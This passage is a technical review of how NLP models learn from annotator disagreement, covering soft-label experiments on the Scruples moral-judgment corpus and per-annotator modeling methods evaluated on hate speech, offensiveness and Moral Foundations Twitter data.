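If a comparison leaves out temperature scaling, an improvement attributed to training on label distributions may be one that tuning a single number, the temperature, could have produced. Lourie and colleagues scaled every model before comparing cross-entropies on *Scruples*, so their majority-vote models already had this correction.

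## Experiments on Scruples, a corpus of moral verdicts

Lourie and colleagues trained two language models on the moral judgments in *Scruples* to compare majority-vote labels, soft labels, vote counts and a Dirichlet-multinomial output. They also estimated the best score that any model could reach. Training on the annotators' votes instead of the majority label helped slightly in almost every case.

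### Anecdotes and action pairs

The larger part of the corpus holds 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmITheAsshole, a section of the website Reddit where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with an abbreviation for one of five verdicts. Lourie and colleagues collected 626,714 verdicts posted between November 2018 and April 2019. That is about 19 per anecdote on average, well above the median of eight, because a few anecdotes drew huge numbers of comments. In the development set, the 2,500 anecdotes set aside for tuning and comparing models, the votes fell as follows:

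| Verdict | Abbreviation | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| The other person is in the wrong | NTA | 54.4% |
| The writer is in the wrong | YTA | 29.8% |
| Nobody is in the wrong | NAH | 8.9% |
| Everyone is in the wrong | ESH | 4.8% |
| More information needed | INFO | 2.1% |

The last option is a request for facts, not a verdict, so a split vote can mix moral disagreement with missing information, and entropy doesn't separate the two. Lourie and colleagues present as clean-cut an anecdote in which the writer built a workout around a single gym machine. Five people blamed the writer, one blamed others, one blamed nobody and two wanted more information, which gives an entropy of 1.66 bits. They present as divisive an anecdote about keeping quiet while a friend cheats on his wife. Its votes split 7 to 8 between two verdicts, which gives an entropy of only 1.00 bits.

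The smaller part contains 10,000 pairs of actions. Lourie and colleagues extracted short descriptions from the anecdotes' titles, matched them at random and asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Random matching also produced some very odd pairs, and in one of them workers split 2 to 3 between being hurt that a friend had an abortion and making a roommate pay to eat shared food.

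Each pair has five votes, and pairs in the development and test sets have five more. Before hiring workers, Lourie and colleagues screened them with a program that estimates a worker's reliability from how well they agree with the others. This keeps out careless workers, but it could also keep out careful ones with unusual views, and the votes would then understate how much people disagree.

### How comments became votes

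Forum users give their verdicts in comments, so a program extracted them by searching for the abbreviations and their spelled-out variants. When a comment contained two verdicts, the program took the first unless a word such as "but" came between them. It also recovered the original text of each anecdote from a copy that a forum bot keeps, because writers sometimes edit their posts in response to comments, and the edited text could have revealed the outcome to a model.

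Lourie and colleagues checked 625 comments by hand and found that the program's F1 score, averaged over the five verdicts, was 92%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted labels that are right) and recall (the share of real labels that the program finds). Recall was 94% for "the other person is in the wrong", 86% for "nobody" and 78% for requests for information, so the label distributions slightly understate how common the rarer answers are.

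The voters can read one another's comments, so their verdicts are not independent, although the reply form sits above the comments, which may limit copying. The voters also aren't a sample of any wider public, because they chose to join this forum and chose which stories to answer. Hired workers judged the action pairs, but Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, found no demographic information about them except that they worked on Mechanical Turk.

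### Estimating the best attainable score

When people disagree, no prediction can reach a cross-entropy of zero, so a score of 1.03 means little without a reference point. The usual reference is human performance, but it is hard to get people to state a whole label distribution. Lourie and colleagues instead estimate the score of an oracle that knows, for each story, the probability that a random voter would choose each verdict, but not which votes people actually cast. They call this estimate BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus).

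The calculation uses only the vote counts, not the text. It begins by fitting a single Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha$, to the counts for all the stories, using the likelihood derived in the previous section. For a story with vote counts $n_i$, the plausible label distributions then follow another Dirichlet, with parameters $\alpha + n_i$. The program draws a distribution $\pi_i$ from it, treats the draw as the oracle's prediction and scores it against the votes. It repeats this several thousand times and averages the results. For cross-entropy over $M$ stories, the estimate is

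$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha + n_i)}\left[-\sum_k \frac{n_{ik}}{N_i} \ln \pi_{ik}\right]$$

If the fitted parameters are (1, 1), the plausible distributions for the car story, with its vote of 6 to 4, follow a Dirichlet with parameters (7, 5). The oracle's expected cross-entropy is then 0.717, which is worse than the 0.673 that a perfect copy of the ten votes would achieve, because the oracle predicts how the public would split and a panel of ten rarely matches the public exactly. With 60 votes against 40, the oracle's figure drops to 0.678.

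The same method works for accuracy. *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, an Allen Institute for AI web page that runs the calculation, gives a toy data set of two items with votes of 1 to 3 and 4 to 0, for which the oracle's expected accuracy is 89%. If the votes are 3 to 2 and 0 to 5, it is 76%, because the majority on the closer item could easily have gone the other way.

Lourie and colleagues checked the method on simulated votes, where they knew the oracle's true score. The estimated cross-entropy was off by 0.1% when the simulation imitated the anecdotes, and by 1.1% with only three votes per item. The error was 0.4% when the true distributions did not follow a Dirichlet.

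Those simulations all used independent voters, but the forum's voters are not independent. If commenters copy one another, part of each split depends on the order in which they arrived, and the oracle could not predict that part. BEST treats it as predictable, so the real limit would be worse than the estimate, and the models would be closer to it than they appear. The method also assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict, which is doubtful because an outrageous story may attract more votes.

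### Four losses compared

The two models were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Facebook released in 2018 and 2019. Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned each of them with four losses on both parts of the corpus and reported cross-entropy against soft labels, where lower is better. They also reported macro F1 against majority-vote labels, where higher is better. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes equally, so a rare verdict such as "everyone is in the wrong" matters as much as a common one. These are the development-set results:

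| Model | Training target | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Anecdotes: macro F1 | Pairs: cross-entropy | Pairs: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Majority vote | 1.081 | 0.218 | 0.604 | 0.728 |
| BERT | Soft labels | 1.053 | 0.212 | 0.594 | 0.725 |
| BERT | Vote counts | 1.074 | 0.235 | 0.598 | 0.728 |
| BERT | Dirichlet | 1.059 | 0.232 | 0.595 | 0.729 |
| RoBERTa | Majority vote | 1.043 | 0.278 | 0.578 | 0.757 |
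| RoBERTa | Soft labels | 1.027 | 0.346 | 0.570 | 0.764 |
| RoBERTa | Vote counts | 1.045 | 0.239 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| RoBERTa | Dirichlet | 1.027 | 0.296 | 0.570 | 0.760 |
| Best attainable (BEST) | | 0.735 | 0.682 | 0.495 | 0.848 |

On the anecdotes, training RoBERTa on soft labels instead of majority votes lowered its cross-entropy by 0.016, about 5% of the 0.308 gap between the majority-vote model and the best attainable score. On the action pairs, soft labels lowered it by 0.008, about 10% of a 0.083 gap. For BERT, soft labels closed 8% of the gap on the anecdotes and 9% on the action pairs.

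Cross-entropy can be converted to the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to a randomly chosen commenter's verdict. For RoBERTa, this probability rose from 35.2% to 35.8%, compared with about 48% for the oracle. On the pairs, it rose from 56.1% to 56.6%, compared with 61% for the oracle.

Measuring the gain as a share of the gap is harsh, because most of the gap probably has nothing to do with the labels. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to follow long stories. The gain can also be compared with how much the majority-vote model had learned from the text. A forecast that ignored the story and always gave the overall vote shares would score about 1.13 on the anecdotes, provided that stories with many votes split much like the rest. (The paper's own text-blind baseline, 1.609, gives all five verdicts equal probability and is therefore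 too easy to beat.) RoBERTa trained on majority votes improved on 1.13 by about 0.09, and soft labels added nearly a fifth to that improvement. On the pairs, where an even guess scores 0.693, soft labels added only 7%. So the gain looks larger on the pairs as a share of the gap, but larger on the anecdotes relative to what the model had already learned.

The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of labels. When both models were trained on majority votes, RoBERTa's cross-entropy was lower than BERT's by 0.038 on the anecdotes and 0.026 on the pairs. These differences are between two and just over three times as large as the reductions from training RoBERTa on soft labels instead.

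Soft labels did not consistently improve F1. They raised it from 0.278 to 0.346 for RoBERTa on the anecdotes but lowered it slightly for BERT. On the test set, Lourie and colleagues compared majority votes only with the Dirichlet loss, which lowered RoBERTa's F1 on the anecdotes from 0.305 to 0.302. Human F1 was 0.490, so none of these models was good at predicting the winning verdict.

### A strict test, run once

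Lourie and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model and chose its training settings by its cross-entropy against soft labels. They therefore used the full vote distributions to select even the majority-vote models, which trained only on hard labels. Training on soft labels gave only a small gain over these rescaled models, as expected from the previous section for panels of five or eight members.

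It is less clear whether the gain is bigger than chance variation, because Lourie and colleagues report only one tuned model per method, with no repeated runs or significance tests. They searched 32 settings for each model, and the chosen settings were quite different. RoBERTa trained on batches of 8 anecdotes for ten passes through the data with majority votes, and on batches of 256 for eight passes with soft labels. Some of the 0.016 gain could be due to a luckier search.

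Every training pair has the same number of votes, so the soft-label and count losses are equivalent on the pairs, and any difference between their scores should come from luck. RoBERTa scores 0.570 with both, but BERT scores 0.594 and 0.598. That difference of 0.004 is uncomfortably close to gains of 0.008 and 0.010. Singh and colleagues trained each of their much smaller classifiers ten times and found standard deviations between 0.007 and 0.014 on their two text data sets.

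The best evidence that the gain is real is its consistency. Soft labels beat majority votes in all four combinations of model and data, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the choice of labels made no difference. The Dirichlet loss also did better in all four, and again on the test set, where RoBERTa improved from 1.046 to 1.030 on the anecdotes and from 0.577 to 0.566 on the pairs. The improvement seems most likely to be real but small, though the exact percentages are not reliable.

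### Why vote counts did badly

On the anecdotes, RoBERTa trained on vote counts scored 1.045, slightly worse than with majority votes. BERT gained a little from counts, but less than from soft labels. Lourie and colleagues blame the extra weight the count loss gives popular stories. An anecdote with 2,000 votes gets as much weight as 250 anecdotes with eight votes each. The evaluation weights every anecdote equally, so a few popular stories account for much of the training but barely affect the score. On the pairs, which don't have this imbalance, RoBERTa did as well with counts as with soft labels.

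Lourie and colleagues suggest that the Dirichlet loss has the same weakness and might improve with more even weights. The problem should be much milder there, because extra votes on one story soon stop adding much. Under a Dirichlet-multinomial with concentration $S$, $N$ votes pin down the average split about as precisely as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N(1+S)}{N+S}$$

independent votes would. If $S$ is 10, eight votes are worth 4.9 and 2,000 votes are worth 10.9. The popular story then has about twice the weight of the ordinary one instead of 250 times. This protection disappears if $S$ becomes very large, since the loss then turns back into the plain count loss.

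In cross-entropy on the development set, the Dirichlet output tied with soft labels in both RoBERTa comparisons and did slightly worse in both BERT comparisons. Lourie and colleagues also value it for separating controversy from the model's uncertainty. They support that with plots of individual predictions, but did not test whether the Dirichlet's concentration is lower on the stories the model predicts worst.

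### Looking for traits behind the votes

If voters split on the action pairs because they hold different values, a person's answer to one pair should help predict that person's answers to others. To test this, Lourie and colleagues drew 20 pairs at random, collected answers from 1,000 additional workers, and fitted a model in which a few hidden traits per worker influence all of that worker's answers. They took the idea from moral foundations theory, which holds that people differ in how much weight they give a few basic concerns, such as care and fairness.

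A model with hidden traits explained the answers little better than one that treated every answer as independent. Taken at face value, this suggests the disagreement on the pairs was mostly arbitrary. That is plausible because the actions were paired at random, so many pairs compare unrelated actions, neither of which is clearly worse.

However, this was a poor test. It measured the fit against a benchmark that assigns each complete set of 20 answers a probability equal to its observed frequency. There are over a million possible sets and only 1,000 workers, so most workers' answers were probably unique and the benchmark came close to memorizing them. Even a correct model of the traits would have left much unexplained by that standard.

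### Later uses of the corpus

These results come from language models that were current in 2020, and nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison on *Scruples* with newer ones. A model that follows long stories better could distinguish more finely between divisive and clear-cut cases, so it might benefit more from training on soft labels. But it might equally learn those differences from majority votes.

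The closest recent experiment, by Singh and colleagues, used no moral data. Soft labels reduced KL divergence by 13% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, by 16% on politeness ratings and by 32% on ambiguous photographs. Their abstract gives 32% as the average, but the three results in their table average about 20%. These reductions look much larger than 5% of a gap, but Singh and colleagues do not report temperature scaling for their majority-vote models, so some of the improvement may come from correcting overconfidence. The difference is therefore weak evidence about whether votes matter less on moral questions.

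Most later work ignores how the votes were split. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) tests models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on *Scruples* with various prompts and scores them by accuracy. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) uses new data from the same forum and labels each post with the verdict of its most popular comment, an even narrower basis than a majority vote. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) is an exception because it compares models' answers with the vote shares on newer Reddit dilemmas.

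The best-known system to use the corpus was Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that gives short moral verdicts on situations people type in. The first version, described in *Delphi* (2021), used only the action pairs from *Scruples* and turned each into a choice between action 1 and action 2, so a 3-to-2 vote and a 5-to-0 vote produced the same training label. The training data listed in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) no longer included *Scruples*.

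The forum still influenced Delphi through two other data sets, *Social Chemistry* and *Moral Stories*, which account for nearly all of the 1.7 million judgments in the 2025 version. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues point out that r/AmITheAsshole supplied all or much of the source text for both.

### Whether a forum's verdicts have any moral authority

A natural objection is that commenters on an internet forum have no standing to decide who is in the wrong. Talat and colleagues make a similar objection to Delphi, arguing that an average of moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct" (quoted in Fraser and colleagues). Fraser and colleagues then gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires, reworded to suit its format. Its answers put the most weight on personal autonomy, care and fairness, much as younger Americans'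 answers tend to, and the researchers conclude that Delphi reflects the groups who labelled its data.

Lourie and colleagues reply that they set out to describe norms, not prescribe them. Their model predicts how one community will react. They warn in the paper that that community's norms may be inappropriate elsewhere, and add on the project's code page that these are not "necessarily the right norms to use" in any particular application. Jiang and colleagues likewise release Delphi's training data without endorsing the judgments in it.

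The reply is sound for prediction, since a sociologist can forecast a vote without thinking that the voters are right. The reply is harder to defend when a system presents the forecast as a verdict. Delphi answers "it's wrong" or "it's okay", and a user who reads that is unlikely to take it as a prediction of what crowd workers in the United States would say.

Keeping the votes makes it less likely that a prediction of people's verdicts will be mistaken for a judgment of what is right. In one divisive anecdote, a stranger messaged the writer asking for sex, and the writer agreed to meet but sent the address of a Holocaust museum. Of 62 commenters, 38 sided with the writer, 17 blamed the writer alone, five blamed everyone and two wanted more information. A prediction that about 61% of commenters would side with the writer is about the commenters, and anyone can check it against the thread.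 Predicting the vote more accurately would not settle whether the writer should have done it.

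## Experiments with models that predict each annotator

The *Scruples* models predict what share of readers would blame the woman for keeping her car from her brother, but not which readers. An annotator-specific model predicts each reader's answer separately. The training data must identify who gave each label, and the model can outperform others only if people differ in stable ways, for instance if one reader is generally severe and another nearly always sides with family. Such models therefore help test whether moral disagreement contains anything learnable beyond the overall split.

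The model designs differ mostly in how much variation between annotators they allow, and therefore in how many labels they need from each annotator.

### A separate output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of one shared language model. The language model (BERT) turns a text $x$ into 768 numbers, $h(x)$, and annotator $j$'s head turns those numbers into label probabilities:

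$$p_j(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_j h(x) + b_j)$$

With two labels, $W_j$ has 2 × 768 entries and $b_j$ has two, so each annotator adds 1,538 parameters. The loss sums the cross-entropies for only the labels that annotators gave. Every label trains the shared model, but only annotator $j$'s labels train head $j$. Since each head has its own weights for all 768 features, one head can predict harsh judgments about broken promises and lenient ones about property while another predicts the reverse.

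To get back to a single label, Davani and colleagues take the likeliest label from every head and count a majority vote. Averaging the probabilities of all $M$ heads gives a label distribution instead:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j(c \mid x)$$

Counting the heads' votes and averaging their probabilities can give different results. If ten heads each give "wrong" a probability of 0.6, the vote is 10 to 0 but the average is 0.6. If six heads are almost sure of "wrong" and four are almost sure of "not wrong", the vote is 6 to 4 and the average is about 0.6. A single predicted distribution would be the same in both cases. The separate heads show whether the model can predict which annotators will answer "wrong", although a head may also give a probability near 0.6 because it had too little data.

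Davani and colleagues tested the per-annotator heads on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 social media posts with about three labels each from a pool of 18 annotators. Scored against majority-vote labels, the heads reached an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on the majority votes. Training 18 separate networks took seven times as long and reached only 53.5, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. Davani and colleagues suggest that the heads did better because majority labels can contradict each other. Two posts with the same insult may get opposite majority labels because different annotators labelled them, even if each annotator is consistent.

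That is plausible, but the gain of 2.2 points is not very reliable. Another version gave each annotator one sigmoid output instead of two softmax outputs. With two labels, both versions can express exactly the same predictions, yet this one scored 56.9. The difference of 2.6 points between them probably came from details of the training.

On a set of Reddit comments labelled for six emotions by 82 annotators, the model with a separate head for each annotator scored higher than the majority-vote model on only two emotions. Some heads had no positive examples to learn from. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the multi-head model scored higher on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of the scores still largely overlapped.

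On the Gab posts, the variance of the heads' votes tracked annotators' disagreement more closely than the majority-vote model's confidence did. However, a network that Davani and colleagues trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so flagging divisive texts doesn't require a model of each annotator.

### A correction to a shared answer

Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, allow annotators to differ much less. Their network first produces one set of label probabilities, $\sigma(x)$, for everybody. A "crowd layer" then converts this shared answer into a prediction for annotator $r$:

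$$o^r = \mathrm{softmax}(W^r \sigma(x))$$

With $K$ labels, the matrix $W^r$ has $K^2$ entries, so each annotator needs four parameters for two labels and 64 for eight. Simpler versions multiply each entry of $\sigma$ by a weight or add a bias to it, and need only $K$ parameters per annotator. Developers remove the crowd layer after training and use $\sigma$ as the single answer, so they don't need to combine predictions for each annotator.

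The design follows the older tradition of looking for one true label. In one test, crowd workers labelled 1,000 photographs of places, with about 2.5 labels per photograph, and were right 69% of the time on average. A network trained on their majority votes classified 76.7% of new photographs correctly, compared with 83.2% for a network with a crowd layer and 90.0% for one trained on the true labels.

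But the loss doesn't force $\sigma$, the network's shared answer, to be correct. If the network swaps "dog" and "cat" in $\sigma$ and every annotator's matrix swaps them back, it predicts the annotators' labels equally well even though $\sigma$ is wrong about every animal. Rodrigues and Pereira discourage such solutions by starting each matrix as the identity, which leaves the order of the labels unchanged. They found that even adding a bias alongside the matrix began to cause such problems.

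For the car story, the shared answer would be roughly the crowd's general view. That answer is the only information about the story that a crowd layer receives, so if a story about family and a story about money have the same shared answer, the layer must predict that a given reader will reach the same verdict on both. It can represent how severely a reader judges, but not whether the reader cares more about family than about money.

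### Annotator embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network learns in order to represent something, here a person. In AART (Annotator Aware Representations for Texts), Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, add an annotator's embedding $f(a_j)$ to the text's representation $e(x)$:

$$g(x, a_j) = e(x) + f(a_j)$$

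One classification layer, shared by all annotators, then turns the sum into label probabilities. Each annotator adds 768 parameters, half as many as a separate head. The real saving is larger if the classification layer is linear, as the paper's description suggests. Writing its weights as $W$ and its bias as $c$,

$$W\big(e(x) + f(a_j)\big) + c = \big(W e(x) + c\big) + W f(a_j)$$

The last term does not depend on the text, so the embedding raises or lowers each label's score by a fixed amount. With two labels, only the difference between the two amounts matters. The embedding's 768 numbers therefore reduce to one, which is how readily the annotator picks one label over the other. Like the crowd layer, the model can then represent severity but not opposed priorities, but estimating one number doesn't take many labels.

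The loss has two extra terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_j \lVert f(a_j) \rVert + \alpha \sum_{j,j'} \mathcal{L}_C(j,j')$$

The first term of the loss is the cross-entropy on individual labels. The second keeps annotator embeddings small, so that an annotator with few labels stays close to the average. The third pulls together the embeddings of annotators who gave a text the same label and pushes apart those of annotators who disagreed. To get a single label for a text, Mokhberian and colleagues take a majority vote over the predictions for all annotators.

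With two labels and 768 text features, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | What each annotator can change | Parameters per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Separate head | The weight of every text feature | 1,538 |
| Crowd layer with a matrix | How the shared answer maps to a label | 4 |
| Crowd layer with a bias | The overall preference for each label | 2 |
| Embedding added to the text | The overall preference for each label, if the classifier is linear | 768 |

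Xu and Jurgens also describe newer systems in which a second network generates a small set of adjustments to the language model for each annotator. These adjustments again let the system account for people responding differently to the same features of a text.

### Tests on offensiveness, irony and toxicity

Mokhberian and colleagues compared a model that uses annotator embeddings, a model with a separate head for each annotator, and a model trained on majority votes, which makes the same prediction for every annotator. They scored all three on individual labels in two ways. The first averages each annotator's macro F1, so a person with ten labels counts as much as a person with a thousand. The second pools all the labels.

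| Task | Scoring | Majority-vote model | Separate heads | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Annotators equal | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | Annotators equal | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxicity | Annotators equal | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Offensiveness | Labels pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony | Labels pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxicity | Labels pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

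Separate heads for each annotator beat the majority-vote model on all three tasks when the score pools all labels, but they do worse than a model that ignores differences between annotators when every annotator counts equally. This is because many heads have few labels to learn from. The offensiveness data has 819 annotators with an average of 60 labels each, and only about half of those labels were used for training, which is very little for a head with 1,538 parameters. A small group of prolific annotators supplied a large part of the labels, and their heads work well enough to raise the pooled score.

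Accuracy by annotator fits this explanation. On offensiveness, the gap in accuracy between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and everyone else was 0.14 for separate heads and 0.06 for embeddings. On irony, where the 74 annotators labelled about 190 texts each, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.02. Embeddings beat the majority-vote model on irony by 1.1 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

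The majority-vote model did worst at predicting dissenters' labels. On toxicity, its accuracy differed by 0.20 between the quarter of annotators who least often voted with the majority and the rest, compared with 0.04 for the model with annotator heads and 0.05 for the one with annotator embeddings. But modeling individual annotators hardly improved predictions of the majority vote. When Mokhberian and colleagues scored the three models against majority-vote labels, the scores on offensiveness, for example, were 78.6, 79.0 and 79.7.

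The majority-vote model had neither the individual labels nor the annotators' identities, so the comparison changes two things at once. Identity probably matters more here, because F1 depends only on which label is predicted as most likely. With two labels, training on all the votes should usually lead to the same prediction as training on majorities.

### Groups of like-minded annotators

Another remedy for sparse labels is to pool annotators who tend to agree. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how far each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They then ran a standard clustering algorithm on the distances $1 - \kappa$, with the number of clusters equal to the smallest number of labels on any text, usually three. Each cluster works like a single annotator with its own head,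 and its label for a text is the majority label among its members. The final answer is the majority vote of the clusters' predictions.

In a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets labelled for sentiment, one of the 11 annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Clustering put the annotators into groups of three, three and five. This gives the heads more labels to learn from, but the final vote can now go against the majority of annotators. If two of the three members in each small cluster choose "positive", those four annotators can outvote the other seven.

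Fifteen of the 40 data sets, all on sentiment, emotion or hate speech, had enough annotators to cluster. Heads for clusters scored higher than heads for individuals on 11 of them. They also beat the majority-vote model on all 15, but on three data sets that model had apparently learned nothing. On the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, for example, its F1 of 23.5 is about what a model would get by always predicting "negative". The gains of 26 to 39 points on those three data sets are therefore weak evidence for clustering. Belay and colleagues scored everything against majority-vote labels, so their experiment also doesn't show whether clusters preserve minority views better than a majority vote does.

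### Demographics and identity

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a model could use annotators' age, gender, race and education to predict the labels of people it had not seen in training. They used about 147,000 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, and began each input text with an arbitrary number identifying the annotator, a short demographic description, or both. The baseline was trained on the same individual labels without this information, so the comparison isolates the benefit of knowing the annotator.

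When the model predicted how annotators in its training data would label new texts, demographic descriptions helped a little on all five tasks and identity numbers helped much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the number alone. Neither helped noticeably for annotators absent from the training data.

The small benefit from demographics seems to have come from identifying individual annotators. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, while only one was a man from the Pacific Islands in his late forties without a college degree. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic descriptions improved predictions mainly for people with a unique profile, with no consistent gain for common profiles. They note that people with rare profiles may also have had more distinctive experiences. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig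 and colleagues in which demographics helped and ID numbers did not, so the result may depend on the data.

Identity numbers also brought the predicted label distributions closer to the real ones, mostly on texts the annotators disagreed about. But those distributions are for a known set of people. To predict a new person's labels, a model apparently needs some of them first, either as further training data or in a language model's prompt.

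### Moral foundations on Twitter

The most thorough test on moral data uses the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC), which has 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Twenty-three trained annotators labeled the corpus, with three or four annotators for most tweets. They marked whether each tweet expressed any of five moral foundations, each with a virtue and a vice: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, and purity/degradation.

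This task differs from judging the woman with the car because the annotators marked which moral concerns a tweet expresses, not whether they shared them. Someone can recognise an appeal to purity without caring about purity, so differences between annotators may come from how they applied their training, their own values, or both.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained a separate classifier for each foundation with the labels virtue, vice and absent. Their baseline is an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. One extension adds a bias $B_j$ for each annotator to the shared scores:

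$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h(x) + b + B_j)$$

This takes three parameters per annotator, or 69 in total. The other extension first compresses the text to 256 features, $z(x)$, and gives each annotator a linear layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_j z(x) + b_j)$$

Each annotator has 3 × 256 + 3 = 771 parameters, for a total of 17,733 across all annotators. The second model is a set of separate heads on a compressed representation of the text, although Ren and colleagues present both models as adaptations of the crowd layer. Separate heads can capture annotators' responses to different things in a tweet, while the bias alone can capture only how readily each annotator uses each label.

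Macro F1 on individual labels, averaged over five splits of the data, was as follows:

| Foundation | No annotator information | Bias per annotator | Linear layer per annotator | Gain from linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
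| Overall, as published | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

(The five scores in the bias column actually average 66.6.)

The linear layer does best by a wide margin, although separate heads did worst in the equal-weight tests on offensiveness, irony and toxicity. The number of labels per person probably explains the difference. MFTC's annotators gave about 5,600 labels each on average, compared with 60 in the offensiveness data. That gap alone could make annotator identity look more useful on moral data than on other tasks.

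The Gab Hate Corpus, whose 18 annotators averaged about 4,800 labels each, would be a fairer comparison. Davani and colleagues report an F1 of 63.2 on its individual labels but give no such score for a model without annotator identities, so we can't tell whether the gain was smaller than on MFTC.

### What the ten points measure

Ren and colleagues' main baseline almost certainly learned from the individual labels, without information about which annotator gave each one, though they don't say so outright. They describe keeping every individual label as a training example, using the same training process for all three models wherever possible, and training the baseline on aggregated labels specifically for a later comparison.

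If so, it had already kept all the votes, and the 10-point gain comes from adding annotators' identities. The gain does not show that training on all the votes beats training on a majority label. It is also partly a result of the scoring. A model without identities must make the same prediction for everyone who labelled a tweet. If 40% of annotators would mark a tweet for purity, its best prediction is "absent", and it misses every purity label on that tweet. A model with identities can learn which annotators use the label freely and predict many of those labels correctly, even if the annotators are not expressing different moral values.

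A simpler method gives an idea of how much the bias-only model had learned. Ren and colleagues replaced its learned biases with a table of how often each annotator used each label, relative to how often all annotators did. Performance was about the same. Bayes' rule shows why this could work. Suppose that annotators differ only in how often they use each label, and that the tweets they give a certain label look alike whoever gave it. Then

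$$P(c \mid x, a) \propto P(c \mid x) \cdot \frac{P(c \mid a)}{P(c)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the fraction into a fixed amount that is added to each label's score, exactly as a bias is.

Ren and colleagues argue that the learned biases still contain additional information, because their sizes differ from those in the table. This is weak evidence, since any additional information did not noticeably improve the predictions. The simplest explanation is that the bias-only model learned how often each annotator uses each label. That does not explain the further six points from the linear layer, which may come from annotators responding to different features of a tweet.

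Ren and colleagues also stress that the gains are larger for the foundations on which annotators agree less (authority, loyalty and purity) than for care and fairness. They connect this with a finding in moral psychology that people across the political spectrum support care and fairness, while fewer people endorse the other three. But loyalty gains 7.9 points and care gains 7.7, so only authority and purity clearly stand out. These two also had the lowest baselines and so the most room to improve. The pattern is therefore less convincing as evidence that the model had picked up moral values.

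Low agreement would produce larger gains under almost any explanation of the disagreement. If annotators had merely understood the instructions for purity differently, and each had applied one reading consistently, knowing which annotator gave a label would still improve predictions. Ren and colleagues had no access to the annotators' politics or their answers to moral questionnaires, which could have helped separate these explanations.

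### When identity gives away the topic

MFTC's annotators did not all label the same tweets. Ren and colleagues drew a network connecting annotators who had at least 500 tweets in common, and it split into separate groups. An annotator's identity therefore carries information about a tweet's topic. If purity is common in one group's tweets and rare in another's, a model could make better predictions by learning which group an annotator belongs to, even if everyone within a group labelled identically.

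This probably explains only part of the gain. The baseline also had each tweet's words, which usually reveal its topic. The learned biases also differ among annotators who labelled similar tweets. Of four people in one group, two leaned towards the "harm" label and two towards "absent". The two who leaned towards "harm" differed on fairness, where one leaned towards "absent" and the other away from it. Ren and colleagues kept all the labels for a tweet in either the training data or the test data, so the models could not have memorised other annotators' labels for a test tweet.

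Ren and colleagues don't report results for a baseline that is given each tweet's topic, or the gain within each group of annotators who saw the same tweets. These two controls would settle how much the topic matters.

The same division between groups causes problems when the model has to produce a single label for each tweet. Ren and colleagues averaged the predicted distributions of all 23 annotators for each tweet and compared the most likely label with the aggregated one. The bias-only model did about as well as a BERT trained directly on aggregated labels. It has an advantage because a training penalty keeps the average bias close to zero, so averaging the annotators roughly recovers the shared prediction. The linear layers did substantially worse, and many had to judge topics that their annotators had never labelled. Averaging only the annotators who had worked on a tweet's topic might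 help, but the paper doesn't test this.

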